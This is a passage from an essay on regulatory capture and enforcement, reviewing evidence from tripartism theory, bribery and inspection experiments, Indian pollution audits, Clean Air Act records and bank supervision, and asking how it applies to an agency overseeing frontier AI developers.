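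Firms are more likely to object that the groups would be zealots. A group that sues developers who have behaved well would destroy their reason to cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that groups often behave this way because agencies shut them out. A group that cannot tell whether a firm has complied will always prefer harshness. Under the payoffs in the table, harshness brings the public 5 instead of 4 if the firm complied, and 3 instead of 2 if it cheated. A group that can see the evidence can leave alone the firms that complied, and one that expects to be at the next meeting has some incentive to be reasonable at this one. If it sues anyway, it still has to convince a judge.

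The studies of workplace safety that Ayres and Braithwaite cite found more weakness and apathy than zeal. In one American scheme, a worker on a safety committee described a manager who announced decisions without giving reasons. Ayres and Braithwaite's reply assumes, though, that the group shares the law's aims. A group that wanted to stop the development of advanced AI altogether would gain nothing from a developer's compliance with a law that allows that development, even if the group had more information.

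The hardest objection to tripartism for AI concerns expertise and secrecy. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that tripartism will not work where the weaker party has no base of power or information, and they want the state to pay for groups' lawyers and technical consultants. In their nursing home example, residents have an advantage because they eat the food every day and know whether it arrives cold. The public has no such experience of an unreleased model.

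Money could buy some expertise, but it would not make the information safe to share. A developer's test results may describe how to get a model to help with a cyberattack, or contain details that a competitor could copy. The first right gives all of this to every member of the group. A larger membership makes a leak more likely, but Ayres and Braithwaite rely on well-informed members to keep the group's leaders honest.

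### Evaluators and whistleblowers

One way around the secrecy problem is to show the information to a few state-vetted outside evaluators. They could check a developer's claims and report their findings to the agency or to a court sitting in private. But an evaluator without the right to sue can only object, as METR did to part of Anthropic's risk report.

Who pays the evaluators also matters. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which proposes that governments license private regulators and have AI companies buy their services, acknowledges that these regulators might help their customers cheat. The scheme is attractive partly because a government could watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, but with nine frontier developers it would have about as many regulators to watch as companies. *Both eyes open* (2023) argues that many private regulators with overlapping duties would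 be harder to capture than a single public one, but does not include capture in its model. It also warns that the rewards for being first to market could outweigh any incentive the government offers.

Whistleblowers already know a company's secrets, and governments could also give some of them the power to enforce the law. Medieval English law let private citizens prosecute on the state's behalf, through what are called qui tam suits. The US Congress revived these suits in the 1980s for use against people who defraud the government, and *Tripartism* reports that many cases followed, mostly against defence contractors. Defence contractors also do secret work, so these cases are a useful precedent for AI developers.

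A similar right for AI company staff would make a developer's hidden faults more likely to come out. But an employee usually comes forward only once, after something has gone wrong, and no outsider would be in the ordinary meetings where an agency decides to let something pass. An agency could fill more of that gap by combining vetted evaluators, protected whistleblowers and a public-interest group that sees edited reports, though the group would still have to trust whoever edited them.

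### Capture by shared outlook

In the forms of capture discussed so far, the firm has to pay for influence. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) distinguishes capture through material self-interest from cultural capture. The first works through bribes, agency budgets that depend on the industry, pressure from legislators whom firms support, and the hope of a better-paid job. In cultural capture, officials come to see the world as the industry does, and may sincerely believe they are serving the public.

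James Kwak, an American law professor, describes three ways this happens. Officials tend to agree with people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. He draws partly on experiments. In one, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random.

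His examples from banking are more anecdotal. In 2010, staff from America's new consumer finance bureau visited a large financial institution. When an executive there mistook an employee of the bank's regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself, the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Ordinary contact can have this effect even if no one intends it. Gary Gensler, then chair of the American derivatives regulator, said in 2011 that probably more than 90 percent of 475 recent meetings had been with larger institutions or corporations. Consumer groups took part while Congress debated the new financial law, but could not match the banks' presence once the agencies began working out the details. An AI agency would face a similar imbalance, because it would need to talk to developers constantly just to understand their models.

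Cultural capture undermines the calculation behind tripartism because it raises α without the firm having to buy anything. If the outside groups share the outlook that won over the agency, the firm can win over all N + 1 parties this way. Groups therefore need to differ from the officials in background and outlook, as well as being independent of the firms. A third player does help with one everyday cause of capture that Ayres and Braithwaite identify, officials' dislike of conflict. If going easy on a developer leads to a row with the outside group, officials can no longer avoid conflict by being lenient.

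A shared outlook is also harder to undo. A better offer might win over an official who favours a firm for money, but not one who has adopted the industry's view of the world. Evidence may not change that official's mind either. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan argued at the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. Senior figures criticised him strongly, and the Federal Reserve did not change its policy.

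An obvious weakness of Kwak's theory is that almost any decision that pleases an industry could count as evidence for it. Many of the policies that preceded the 2008 crisis had respectable economic arguments behind them, and officials may simply have found those arguments convincing. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak concedes that the effect is hard to identify in data. He also thinks that the close relationships that make cultural capture possible may help officials and firms share information, so cutting them off could make that sharing harder.

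The conditions he says favour cultural capture fit AI well. They include technical questions that officials struggle to judge for themselves, a prestigious industry with an attractive social purpose, and regulators who resemble the people they regulate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives a more conventional list of rapid innovation, better-informed firms and concentrated resources, and concludes that AI is especially prone to capture. Both lists describe a risk, but neither shows how often capture has happened.

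### What researchers have found in AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with specialists in government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States, who had watched AI policy being made. They counted a policy as captured only if it went against the public interest and industry influence had caused it.

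Most interviewees did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, but many worried about how much influence the industry had. The majority feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. This differs from the common complaint that large AI companies want strict rules to keep out smaller rivals. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition.

The interviewees mostly described influence over what officials know and think about:

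| Form of influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, such as which risks officials discuss | 15 |
| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Deference to the status of executives and engineers | 7 |

No interviewee suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak describes in banking. This is only mildly reassuring, because no American, British or EU agency was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI at the time, so few officials had yet spent years dealing with the same developers. Some interviewees expected more staff to move between government and industry once such rules existed. The sample was also small, and Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Such employees might have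 described the same lobbying as useful advice.

Two later studies looked at documents instead. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 conference paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 mechanisms of capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate, and breaches or disputed readings of existing laws. The paper calls capture an emergency but states that it does not measure how much capture occurs. News coverage would be a poor measure of that anyway, because journalists write more often about companies that fight regulation than about routine compliance.

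Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested a narrower idea, that companies win by supplying regulators with more technical evidence than anyone else. They analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and law. Outside groups can evidently bring evidence to regulators when anyone may take part. But written comments are public, and a developer could try to influence its supervisor in private meetings. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues cite found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, so supplying more evidence may not be enough to prevail.

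## Experiments on escalating enforcement and long relationships

Experiments are a good way to check two assumptions behind the theory, because an experimenter, unlike a regulator, can see every breach and bribe. The first assumption is that firms care how an agency will treat them later, and the second is that firms and officials who meet repeatedly are more likely to trade favours. Most of the experiments used students playing for small sums, but two involved hundreds of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

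### Lenient and strict inspection groups

Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's model of lenient and strict inspection groups with 114 undergraduates at Purdue University, each of whom made 61 choices between complying and violating. In the lenient group, a computer inspected participants 20 percent of the time, fined violators 50 experimental dollars and moved them to the strict group. In the strict group, it inspected participants 50 percent of the time and fined violators 300 experimental dollars. Participants who passed an inspection in the strict group had either a 10 or a 90 percent chance of returning to the lenient group. The chance of another round was always 90 percent, which represents a discount factor (δ) of 0.9.

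The table shows how often participants in the strict group broke the rule, with the model's prediction in brackets.

| Cost of complying | 10% chance of moving back | 90% chance of moving back |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% (0%) | 18% (0%) |
| 200 | 49% (100%) | 37% (0%) |
| 375 | 81% (100%) | 64% (100%) |

The expected fine was 150, so at a cost of 200, complying was worthwhile only for the chance of getting out. Better odds of getting out modestly reduced violations, from 49 to 37 percent overall and from 47 to 29 percent among participants who had already played several sequences. Even when the odds were too poor to justify complying, participants still complied about half the time at that cost, so much of the compliance did not come from the calculation in the model. In the lenient group, the model predicts constant cheating at all three costs, but participants cheated between 73 and 93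 percent of the time.

Cason and Gangadharan explain these results by assuming that people usually pick the more profitable option and make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more. Risk aversion did not help explain the choices. Harrington's most economical scheme leaves a firm only slightly better off if it complies, so people who choose in this way would comply only about half the time. An agency that offers AI developers lighter supervision in return for good conduct should therefore make the offer clearly worth having.

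An earlier experiment gave similar results. *The Good, the Bad, and the Regulator* (Clark, Friesen and Muller, 2004) compared Harrington's scheme with purely random inspection and with a scheme of Friesen's, in which the agency never inspects the lenient group but moves firms to the strict one at random. Under Harrington's scheme, participants complied 12 percent of the time in the lenient group and 75 percent in the strict one. In the closest treatment at Purdue, the rates were 11 and 63 percent. Participants in the 2004 experiment chose between "Option A" and "Option B", while the Purdue students read "comply" and "violate", so the wording probably made little difference.

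Friesen's scheme needed slightly fewer inspections, while Harrington's did well on compliance per inspection. Saving inspections matters a great deal to an agency that oversees thousands of sites, but much less to one that oversees nine AI developers.

Cason and Gangadharan also describe a tax experiment that James Alm and colleagues published in 1993. Some participants who failed an audit faced audits of their later returns, and others faced audits of their earlier ones. Auditing later returns worked less well, because people could cheat until they were caught and then report honestly until the extra audits stopped. Auditing earlier returns prevented them from avoiding detection this way. A pollution inspector usually can't check past emissions, because they have dispersed. An AI agency could check developers' past conduct if the law required them to keep their test results and internal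 messages.

### Bribery between partners and strangers

The most direct test of whether repeated dealings sustain corruption comes from Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, an experiment at the University of Bonn. In each of 30 rounds, a student playing a firm could offer a student playing an official between 1 and 9 talers, the game's currency. Offering cost the firm a fee of 2 talers. If the official accepted, the computer tripled the amount. The official then chose between two decisions:

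- The honest decision paid the firm and the official 36 talers each.
- The manipulated decision paid the firm 56 and the official 30, and took 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session.

Every accepted bribe also carried a 0.3 percent chance that the computer would disqualify both players and cancel their earnings. The instructions never mentioned bribery. A purely selfish official would take the money and then make the honest decision, which pays 6 talers more. A purely selfish firm would foresee this and offer nothing.

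In an earlier experiment, 18 firms each played all 30 rounds with the same official. Abbink repeated the game with 54 new students and reshuffled the pairs every round, as an extreme form of staff rotation. The average offer fell from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and the share of manipulated decisions fell from 43 percent to 14 percent.

Firms in the fixed pairs kept the exchange going by rewarding favours and withholding money when none came, much as an agency playing tit-for-tat rewards compliance. After a manipulated decision, a firm with a permanent partner offered on average 3.4 talers more in the next round than after an honest one. Among strangers the difference was only 1.2 talers.

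The experiment is good evidence that long relationships make corruption easier, but it leaves out any benefits they might bring. Abbink notes that it doesn't account for the cost of training new officials or the knowledge lost when officials rotate. It also replaced the official every round, which no real agency could do.

The results of later experiments are broadly consistent for officials, but less so for firms. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* found that bribed officials in both countries returned the favour less often when they faced strangers. German firms anticipated this and offered bribes less often. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted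 fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions as a result. Rotating an AI agency's supervisors might therefore make them harder to influence without stopping developers from trying.

The Bonn game also lends some support to rare, severe penalties. When Abbink and two colleagues first ran it with fixed pairs, the 0.3 percent risk of disqualification significantly reduced bribery. Even a pair that exchanged a bribe in all 30 rounds had only about a 9 percent chance of disqualification, and participants tended to underestimate such risks. The harm to other players had almost no effect on behaviour. Friesen (2009), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, likewise found in the laboratory that increasing the severity of punishment deterred people more than an equivalent increase in its probability, although studies of real crime tend to find the opposite. One possible reason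 is that governments are more reluctant to impose harsh penalties than mild ones, whereas the computer in an experiment applies both automatically.

### Who pays the auditor

Rotation does little good if each new checker has the same reason to please the firm. In Gujarat, the most polluting plants must have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. No audit firm may serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports. But the plants choose and pay the auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

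The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. Duflo and her co-authors, working with the state regulator, changed the rules for about half of them:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
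4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that only 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and other airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not low enough to look suspicious.

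Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell at the plants with the new rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution. Part of the estimated reduction comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants furthest above the limit made the reductions.

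The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. In order of severity, its responses were letters, formal citations, closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's power. Closure warnings and disconnections made up under a tenth of its actions against plants less than 50 percent over the limit, but over 70 percent of those against plants that exceeded the limit more than tenfold. Better information frightened only plant operators who had reason to expect these measures. The severity of the response tracked the size of the breach, whereas in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid it depends on how a firm reacts to milder measures.

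Some plants avoided the problem by not submitting a report. About 30 percent submitted none in each year, whichever rules applied, and Duflo and her co-authors suspect that the dirtiest plants under the old rules were especially likely not to report. The regulator could in principle close a plant for failing to report. An AI agency that punished bad results more readily than missing ones would give developers the same reason to withhold their results.

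Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomize it separately. The effects might also fade after two years if the college staff began to collude with the auditors.

### Inspectors' discretion

The same researchers studied what happens in Gujarat when inspectors cannot choose which plants to visit. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. According to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in field experiments, the sample was 960 plants, and each plant in the treatment group received a visit in the first quarter of the year, with a 66 percent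 chance of another in each later quarter.

Compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator could choose, it inspected half the plants less than once a year, but it might visit the plants it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Random visits found fewer of the extreme polluters that the regulator would actually punish. In a 2014 draft, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the average inspection imposed about half as much cost on a plant in the treatment group as in the comparison group. In the final version, they calculated that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure comes from simulations with a model fitted to the data, so it is less secure than the small rise in compliance, which they observed directly.

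Inspectors sought out the worst polluters, whereas one would expect inspectors captured by the plants to avoid them. This supports Ayres and Braithwaite's preference for leaving officials with discretion, although inspectors could still have done favours for plants once they arrived. Duflo and her co-authors also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

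An AI agency could visit all nine developers, so it would mostly be choosing which claims to check. *Regulatory Performance of Audit Tournaments and Compliance Observability* (Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan, 2014) examines a rule for making such choices, the audit tournament, in which a firm's chance of inspection rises with the amount it seems to have under-reported. Applying this to AI would require an independent estimate of what a developer should have reported. Results from rivals' similar models might provide a rough one.

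### From students and small plants to AI developers

In the Purdue experiment, complying at a cost of 200 experimental dollars meant giving up about 13 cents, and the median participant earned $12.75. Participants made fewer mistakes as they gained experience, and a developer with a legal department would presumably make fewer still. Such a developer might respond more strongly to an offer of lighter supervision, but it would also cheat more reliably once supervision was relaxed. However, each student decided alone, while a developer's choices come out of arguments between people who want different things.

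The laboratory inspector was also a computer program with fixed rules. Participants could not explain themselves to it, lobby it or take it to court. The inspection experiments therefore tested penalties but not persuasion, which is the base of the pyramid.

The Gujarat experiments involved real officials, but the regulator oversaw around 20,000 plants, and those in the auditor study each had less than about $2m in capital. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10 percent of the plants that later submitted audits. A government would find it far harder to take similar action against one of nine frontier developers, and the developers know this. More honest reports might therefore change an AI company's behaviour less than they changed a textile factory's.

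The finding about auditors seems easier to apply to AI. An evaluator who needs a developer's next contract has a reason to be lenient, whatever the developer's size. The pressure could be even greater in AI because there are so few developers, whereas an auditor in Gujarat who offended one plant had hundreds of other possible clients. Duflo and her co-authors expect reputation to do more to keep auditors honest in concentrated markets, but they add that recent American experience shows reputation is not enough without oversight.

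Nine developers are too few for an experiment that puts some under one regime and the rest under another. An agency could still choose at random which evaluator tests each new model and which results a second team repeats. Repeating some tests might also improve the reports that aren't checked. In Gujarat, there was tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a recent reading of theirs was repeated at another such plant, probably because they realised they could be checked again.

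## Statistical studies of enforcement records

The Gujarat experiments depended on a regulator that let researchers change its rules. Other studies use agencies' records of inspections, ratings and fines, which cover far more firms than any experiment, including some large ones. But agencies choose which firms to inspect and punish, so researchers have to work out whether enforcement changed how firms behaved or badly behaved firms attracted more enforcement.

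### Escalation under the Clean Air Act

In *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer tried to measure what escalation achieves under the US Clean Air Act. A plant that breaks the Act's rules becomes a "violator", and one with serious or repeated violations can become a "high priority violator". That status brings more inspections, larger fines and deadlines for repairs, and it lasts until the plant has resolved every outstanding violation.

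One Texas oil refinery had only minor violations until 2011, when a wrongly closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other pollutants. The regulator classified it as a high priority violator and, because of that status, doubled its fine for a minor release in 2012. The refinery returned to ordinary scrutiny in 2013, after investing twice in pollution control and monitoring.

The study covers 107,705 plants in seven heavily polluting sectors from 2007 to 2013. Blundell and colleagues give these averages, which include the many quarters in which a plant paid nothing:

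| Plant's status | Chance of inspection in a quarter | Average fine per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 |

High priority violators paid about 13 times as much as regular violators, although their pollution did only about 1.7 times as much damage. These averages don't show that escalation works, since the plants with the largest fines may also have committed the worst violations. So Blundell and his co-authors built a model in which three things happen each quarter:

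1. The regulator decides whether to inspect the plant.
2. Using what it has learned, the regulator records any violations, sets any fine and updates the plant's status.
3. A plant that is out of compliance decides whether to invest in pollution control. Investing costs money now but improves its chances of returning to compliance over the next two quarters.

Blundell and colleagues then used the timing of plants' investments to estimate how costly plants found fines, inspections and investment. For about 96 percent of plants, an investment was as costly as a fine of between $218,000 and $450,000. With these estimates, the researchers could simulate how plants would respond to other fines. The figures for fines and damage are averages per plant per quarter.

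| | Existing policy | Equal fines for all violators, same total fines | Equal fines for all violators, same pollution damage | Double fines for high priority violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of plants that are high priority violators | 1.4% | 30.8% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Fines | $320 | $320 | $1,980 | $360 |
| Pollution damage | $1.53m | $4.04m | $1.53m | $1.48m |

Without escalation, pollution damage would be 164 percent higher for the same total fines, and keeping damage at its existing level would require 519 percent more in fines. Doubling the fines for high priority violators would reduce damage by only 3.3 percent. Most of the gain comes from treating repeat offenders more harshly at all, and the existing system already captures most of that gain.

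### Why escalation saves on fines

Fines burden a regulator, which may have to defend them in court and to politicians. In an appendix, Blundell and colleagues use a two-period example to show how escalation gets the same result with fewer fines. A plant with a violation in the first period can pay for a repair, which may clear the violation by the second. Bad luck may also cause a new violation in the second period.

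As an invented example, suppose the repair costs $100,000 and works 80 percent of the time, and the chance of a new violation is 50 percent. The table shows, under three rules, the smallest fine that makes the repair worthwhile and how much a plant that makes the repair should still expect to pay in fines.

| Rule | Fine needed | Expected fines for a plant that repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine every outstanding violation in both periods | $125,000 per violation | $212,500 |
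| Fine only a plant with two outstanding violations | $250,000 | $25,000 |
| Fine only a plant that had a violation and did not try to repair it | $100,000 | $0 |

Under the first rule, the plant pays $125,000 before it can act, so the payment does not affect its decision. Under the second, a plant that tries to repair pays only if the repair fails and a new violation occurs, which happens 10 percent of the time. Under the third, the penalty depends on what the plant did in the past, and a plant that responds properly never pays.

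The third rule works only if the regulator can see whether the plant tried to repair the fault. An inspector can usually check whether a factory has installed a new filter, but it would be harder to check whether an AI developer had corrected a dangerous tendency in a model or only trained the model to pass the test that revealed it.

### What depends on the model

The records show directly that regulators escalate. The figures of 164 and 519 percent come from simulations of untried policies and have wide margins of error. In the simulation behind the 519 percent figure, the 90 percent confidence interval for the average fine is $1,465 to $6,750. The model also estimates an average fine of $320 under existing policy, but plants actually paid about $180.

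Another weakness in the estimate of pollution damage is that Blundell and his co-authors had no detailed pollution readings for most plants, so the simulation gives each plant the average pollution for its status, industry and region. If high priority violators pollute more for reasons unrelated to fines, the simulation exaggerates the harm from ending escalation. The researchers also had to infer most investments from notes in which regulators recorded a violation as resolved. When they checked these investments against Texas records, they found a new pollution-control device within a year for 45 percent of those at plants they could match.

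Two studies of actual changes in enforcement found that compliance improved afterward. *When Threats Become Credible* (Blundell 2019) studied an unexpected increase in Florida's penalties for plants with priority violations. Plants across the state cut emissions and improved compliance, including those that did not face the higher penalties. The plants for which compliance would have been most expensive improved the most. *The Clean Air Act Watch List* (2016) studied a list that the EPA used to track plants of particular concern. A plant's chance of being in violation fell by 10 to 15 percentage points after it first appeared on the list.

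Escalation has its own costs, though. Shimshack and Ward (2018) point out that keeping up a given threat against frequent violators costs a regulator more, because it has to keep carrying the threat out. A regulator may be able to afford this against a refinery, since plants successfully contest fewer than 4 percent of fines in court, according to research that Blundell and his co-authors cite. A frontier developer would have far more money to spend on contesting a penalty, and more reason to spend it if the penalty could delay a model.

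### Agencies with few firms

An agency that oversees thousands of plants can't know most of them well, so comparing agencies helps provide evidence about close relationships between regulators and firms. Grabosky and Braithwaite (1986) compared 96 Australian regulators in *Of Manners Gentle*. They interviewed senior officials, mostly in 1984, and counted the convictions each agency had obtained over about three years. Four features were associated with fewer convictions, but some of these associations weakened or vanished when they allowed for the size of the agency or of its firms.

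| Feature of the agency | Median convictions | Median for comparison | After further checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversees 50 firms or fewer | 0 | 30.5 (over 1,000 firms) | Holds |
| Oversees a single industry | 2.5 | 10.5 (several industries) | Shrinks considerably |
| Same inspectors regularly visit the same firms | 0.5 | 15 (no ongoing contact) | Disappears |
| Most inspectors come from industry | 1.5 | 10 (under a quarter do) | Disappears |

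None of the nine agencies with 50 firms or fewer had prosecuted anyone. Ayres and Braithwaite later cited all four associations without mentioning the checks, which matter most for the association with regular contact. In all sixteen agencies that dealt mainly with large companies, the same inspectors kept returning to the same firms. These agencies had a median of 0.2 convictions per 100 staff, compared with 33 for the others. Among agencies whose firms were smaller or of mixed size, regular contact made almost no difference. The power of the large firms, rather than inspectors' familiarity with them, may therefore explain the lenient enforcement.

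Either explanation is compatible with trust or with capture, since repeated dealings can encourage both. Grabosky and Braithwaite illustrate the problem with Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines, who never prosecuted the large mining companies. He might have feared the political consequences, or his inspectors might have been persuading mine managers to fix problems. Grabosky and Braithwaite suspect that both are partly true, but say their data cannot separate them. Conviction records also do not measure how safe the mines were.

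Many officials explained their leniency toward large companies by saying that these companies were more likely to obey the law. Sixty percent of those interviewed held this view, while only 3 percent thought small firms were more likely to comply. They mostly attributed the difference to large firms' concern for their reputation and spending on compliance staff. Fear of a costly defeat would also have been a reasonable motive for leniency. The Trade Practices Commission, the only agency with a clear policy of giving priority to enforcement against big business, had recently brought a case against Australia's largest transport companies. It lost, faced legal costs larger than its annual budget and decided not to appeal.

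An agency regulating frontier AI developers would oversee about nine firms in one industry, several of them enormous, and its staff would be in constant contact with them. The Australian record suggests that such an agency would hardly ever prosecute, but it doesn't show whether the developers would be behaving well.

### Two examiners for the same bank

The ideal way to detect capture would be to send two officials to the same firm and compare their verdicts. American bank supervision comes close to this, because since the mid-1990s state and federal examiners have taken turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare how strict state and federal examiners were between 1996 and 2010. Because the timetable was fixed in advance, federal examiners were no more likely than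 state examiners to arrive when a bank was in trouble.

Each bank examination ends in a rating from 1, the best, to 5. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed this by upgrading banks more often. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, which probably leave the most room for judgement. An AI agency would have to make many similar judgements, such as whether a developer's managers take its safety staff seriously.

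Banks reported more bad loans, lower profits and more capital under federal supervision, apparently because federal examiners were stricter. Some of these changes began shortly before the federal examiners were due, which suggests that banks were preparing for a stricter examination.

Leniency was also associated with worse outcomes. States with a wider gap between the two sets of examiners' ratings had more bank failures, and more of their banks failed to repay government aid after the financial crisis. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on ratings, because states differ in many other ways. But a wider gap at an individual bank also predicted later failure, so the state examiners were probably missing real problems or putting off dealing with them.

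Both sets of examiners kept returning to the same banks, so repeated contact alone cannot explain why one set was more lenient. Agarwal and colleagues found that state regulators were more lenient when local unemployment was high, and that they had less money and fewer skilled staff. They found no support for the idea that state examiners were seeking jobs in banking. In the abstract of a 2012 version, however, they wrote that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states. The rotation is good evidence that the gap existed, but the reasons for it are more open to dispute.

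If concern for the local economy was the main reason, then in the terms of the capture model, state regulators had a higher α without the banks buying it. Regulators might be lenient with AI developers for the same reason if their government was counting on AI for economic growth. The bank study also found that where banks chose to enter or relocate was related to how lenient each state was, which suggests that developers might favour lenient places too. But the study's main comparison covered only fairly healthy banks and left out the very largest.

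### Familiar auditors and future employers

Since both bank examiners were familiar, the comparison provides little evidence about familiarity itself. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) provide more direct evidence in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, a study of nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had personally audited before. They also reported fewer when the factory, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, which fits the results from Gujarat.

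A factory might have fewer faults on a return visit because it fixed the ones the auditor found last time. That would be a benefit of repeated visits, but it would not explain why it matters whether the same auditor returns. Familiar auditors may become friendlier, or may stop looking where they found nothing before. An AI agency could guard against either by adding one newcomer to each evaluation team, which would lose less knowledge than replacing the whole team.

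Statistical evidence on the revolving door, in which officials leave to work for the industry, is mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them and to other firms that might have hired them. These patents seemed to be of lower quality.

In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the American securities regulator who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. The results were consistent with the idea that lawyers who hope for a private-sector job enforce the law aggressively to show their skill.

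The difference may be due to who does the hiring. A law firm may want someone who has won difficult cases, while a company applying for patents has more to gain from an examiner who grants them. Developers would often be the most likely future employers of an AI agency's technical staff, which makes the patent office the more worrying precedent. In the Australian study, only nine agencies said that industry was poaching their best people, but AI companies can offer salaries that few governments could match.

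### Firms that report their own breaches

The studies so far mostly concern what officials find. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) instead asked whether firms that report their own violations go on to behave better. The EPA reduces penalties for firms that find, disclose and correct their own violations. Toffel and Short found that regulators then shifted their attention away from firms that had reported violations. These firms nevertheless improved both their legal compliance and their environmental performance, so the lighter treatment seems to have been justified.

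The better environmental performance of firms that disclosed violations is encouraging for an agency that would depend on AI developers' own reports, because the usual worry is that a firm will report something minor and then relax its compliance efforts. But firms chose whether to disclose, and those already planning to clean up had the least to fear from regulators' attention. They might have improved even without the scheme. Fewer inspections would also tend to mean fewer recorded violations, although that alone wouldn't explain the better environmental performance. A study of disclosures also can't show what the same firms chose not to report.

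### Detection, conduct and small numbers

Enforcement records include only the violations that someone finds. In the Clean Air Act data, high priority violators had about 29 times as many new violations per quarter as plants in compliance, but regulators also inspected them nearly five times as often. More frequent inspections probably explain part of the difference, and inspectors may also look harder at a plant with a bad reputation. Blundell and colleagues counted plants as compliant if nothing suggested a violation, even when inspectors had not visited within the required time. The finding that plants complied in 95.6 percent of quarters therefore includes some plants that nobody had checked recently.

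The same study follows earlier research in treating plants' own reports as accurate, on the ground that the expected penalty for deliberately deceiving regulators is far greater than the penalty for excess emissions. A researcher could not make that assumption about AI developers, because whether they report honestly is the main question. If an AI agency recorded fewer incidents each year, this could mean that models had become safer, developers had become less frank, or the agency had stopped asking difficult questions. Only an independent check, such as repeating some of the developers' tests, could help distinguish between these explanations.

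The small number of AI developers is a harder limit to overcome. Researchers could detect the effects of escalation because they had 2.36 million quarterly observations, so one unusual refinery could not change the averages much. Among nine developers, one serious case could reverse the result. The closest match in these studies is a group of nine Australian agencies that each regulated 50 firms or fewer, but none of them prosecuted anyone, so they can't be used to compare tough and gentle enforcement when firms are few.

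## Surveys and interviews with regulated firms and inspectors

Researchers have to ask a firm's managers what they expected from an agency and how they felt about its actions, because enforcement records can show only what the agency did. John Braithwaite and the Australian sociologist Toni Makkai did so after 1987, when Australia's federal government took over most nursing home inspection from the states. Reporters had exposed homes where residents lay for hours in urine-soaked sheets, and the government responded with 31 new standards on matters such as health care, privacy and safety.

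### Fear of sanctions in nursing homes

For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991), Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed the directors of nursing at 410 nursing homes around four large cities between May 1988 and March 1990. Of these homes, 242 came from a random sample, in which 96 percent of those approached agreed to take part. Inspectors spent an average of 6.5 hours in each home and had to rate it on every standard, which gave a compliance score from 0 to 31.

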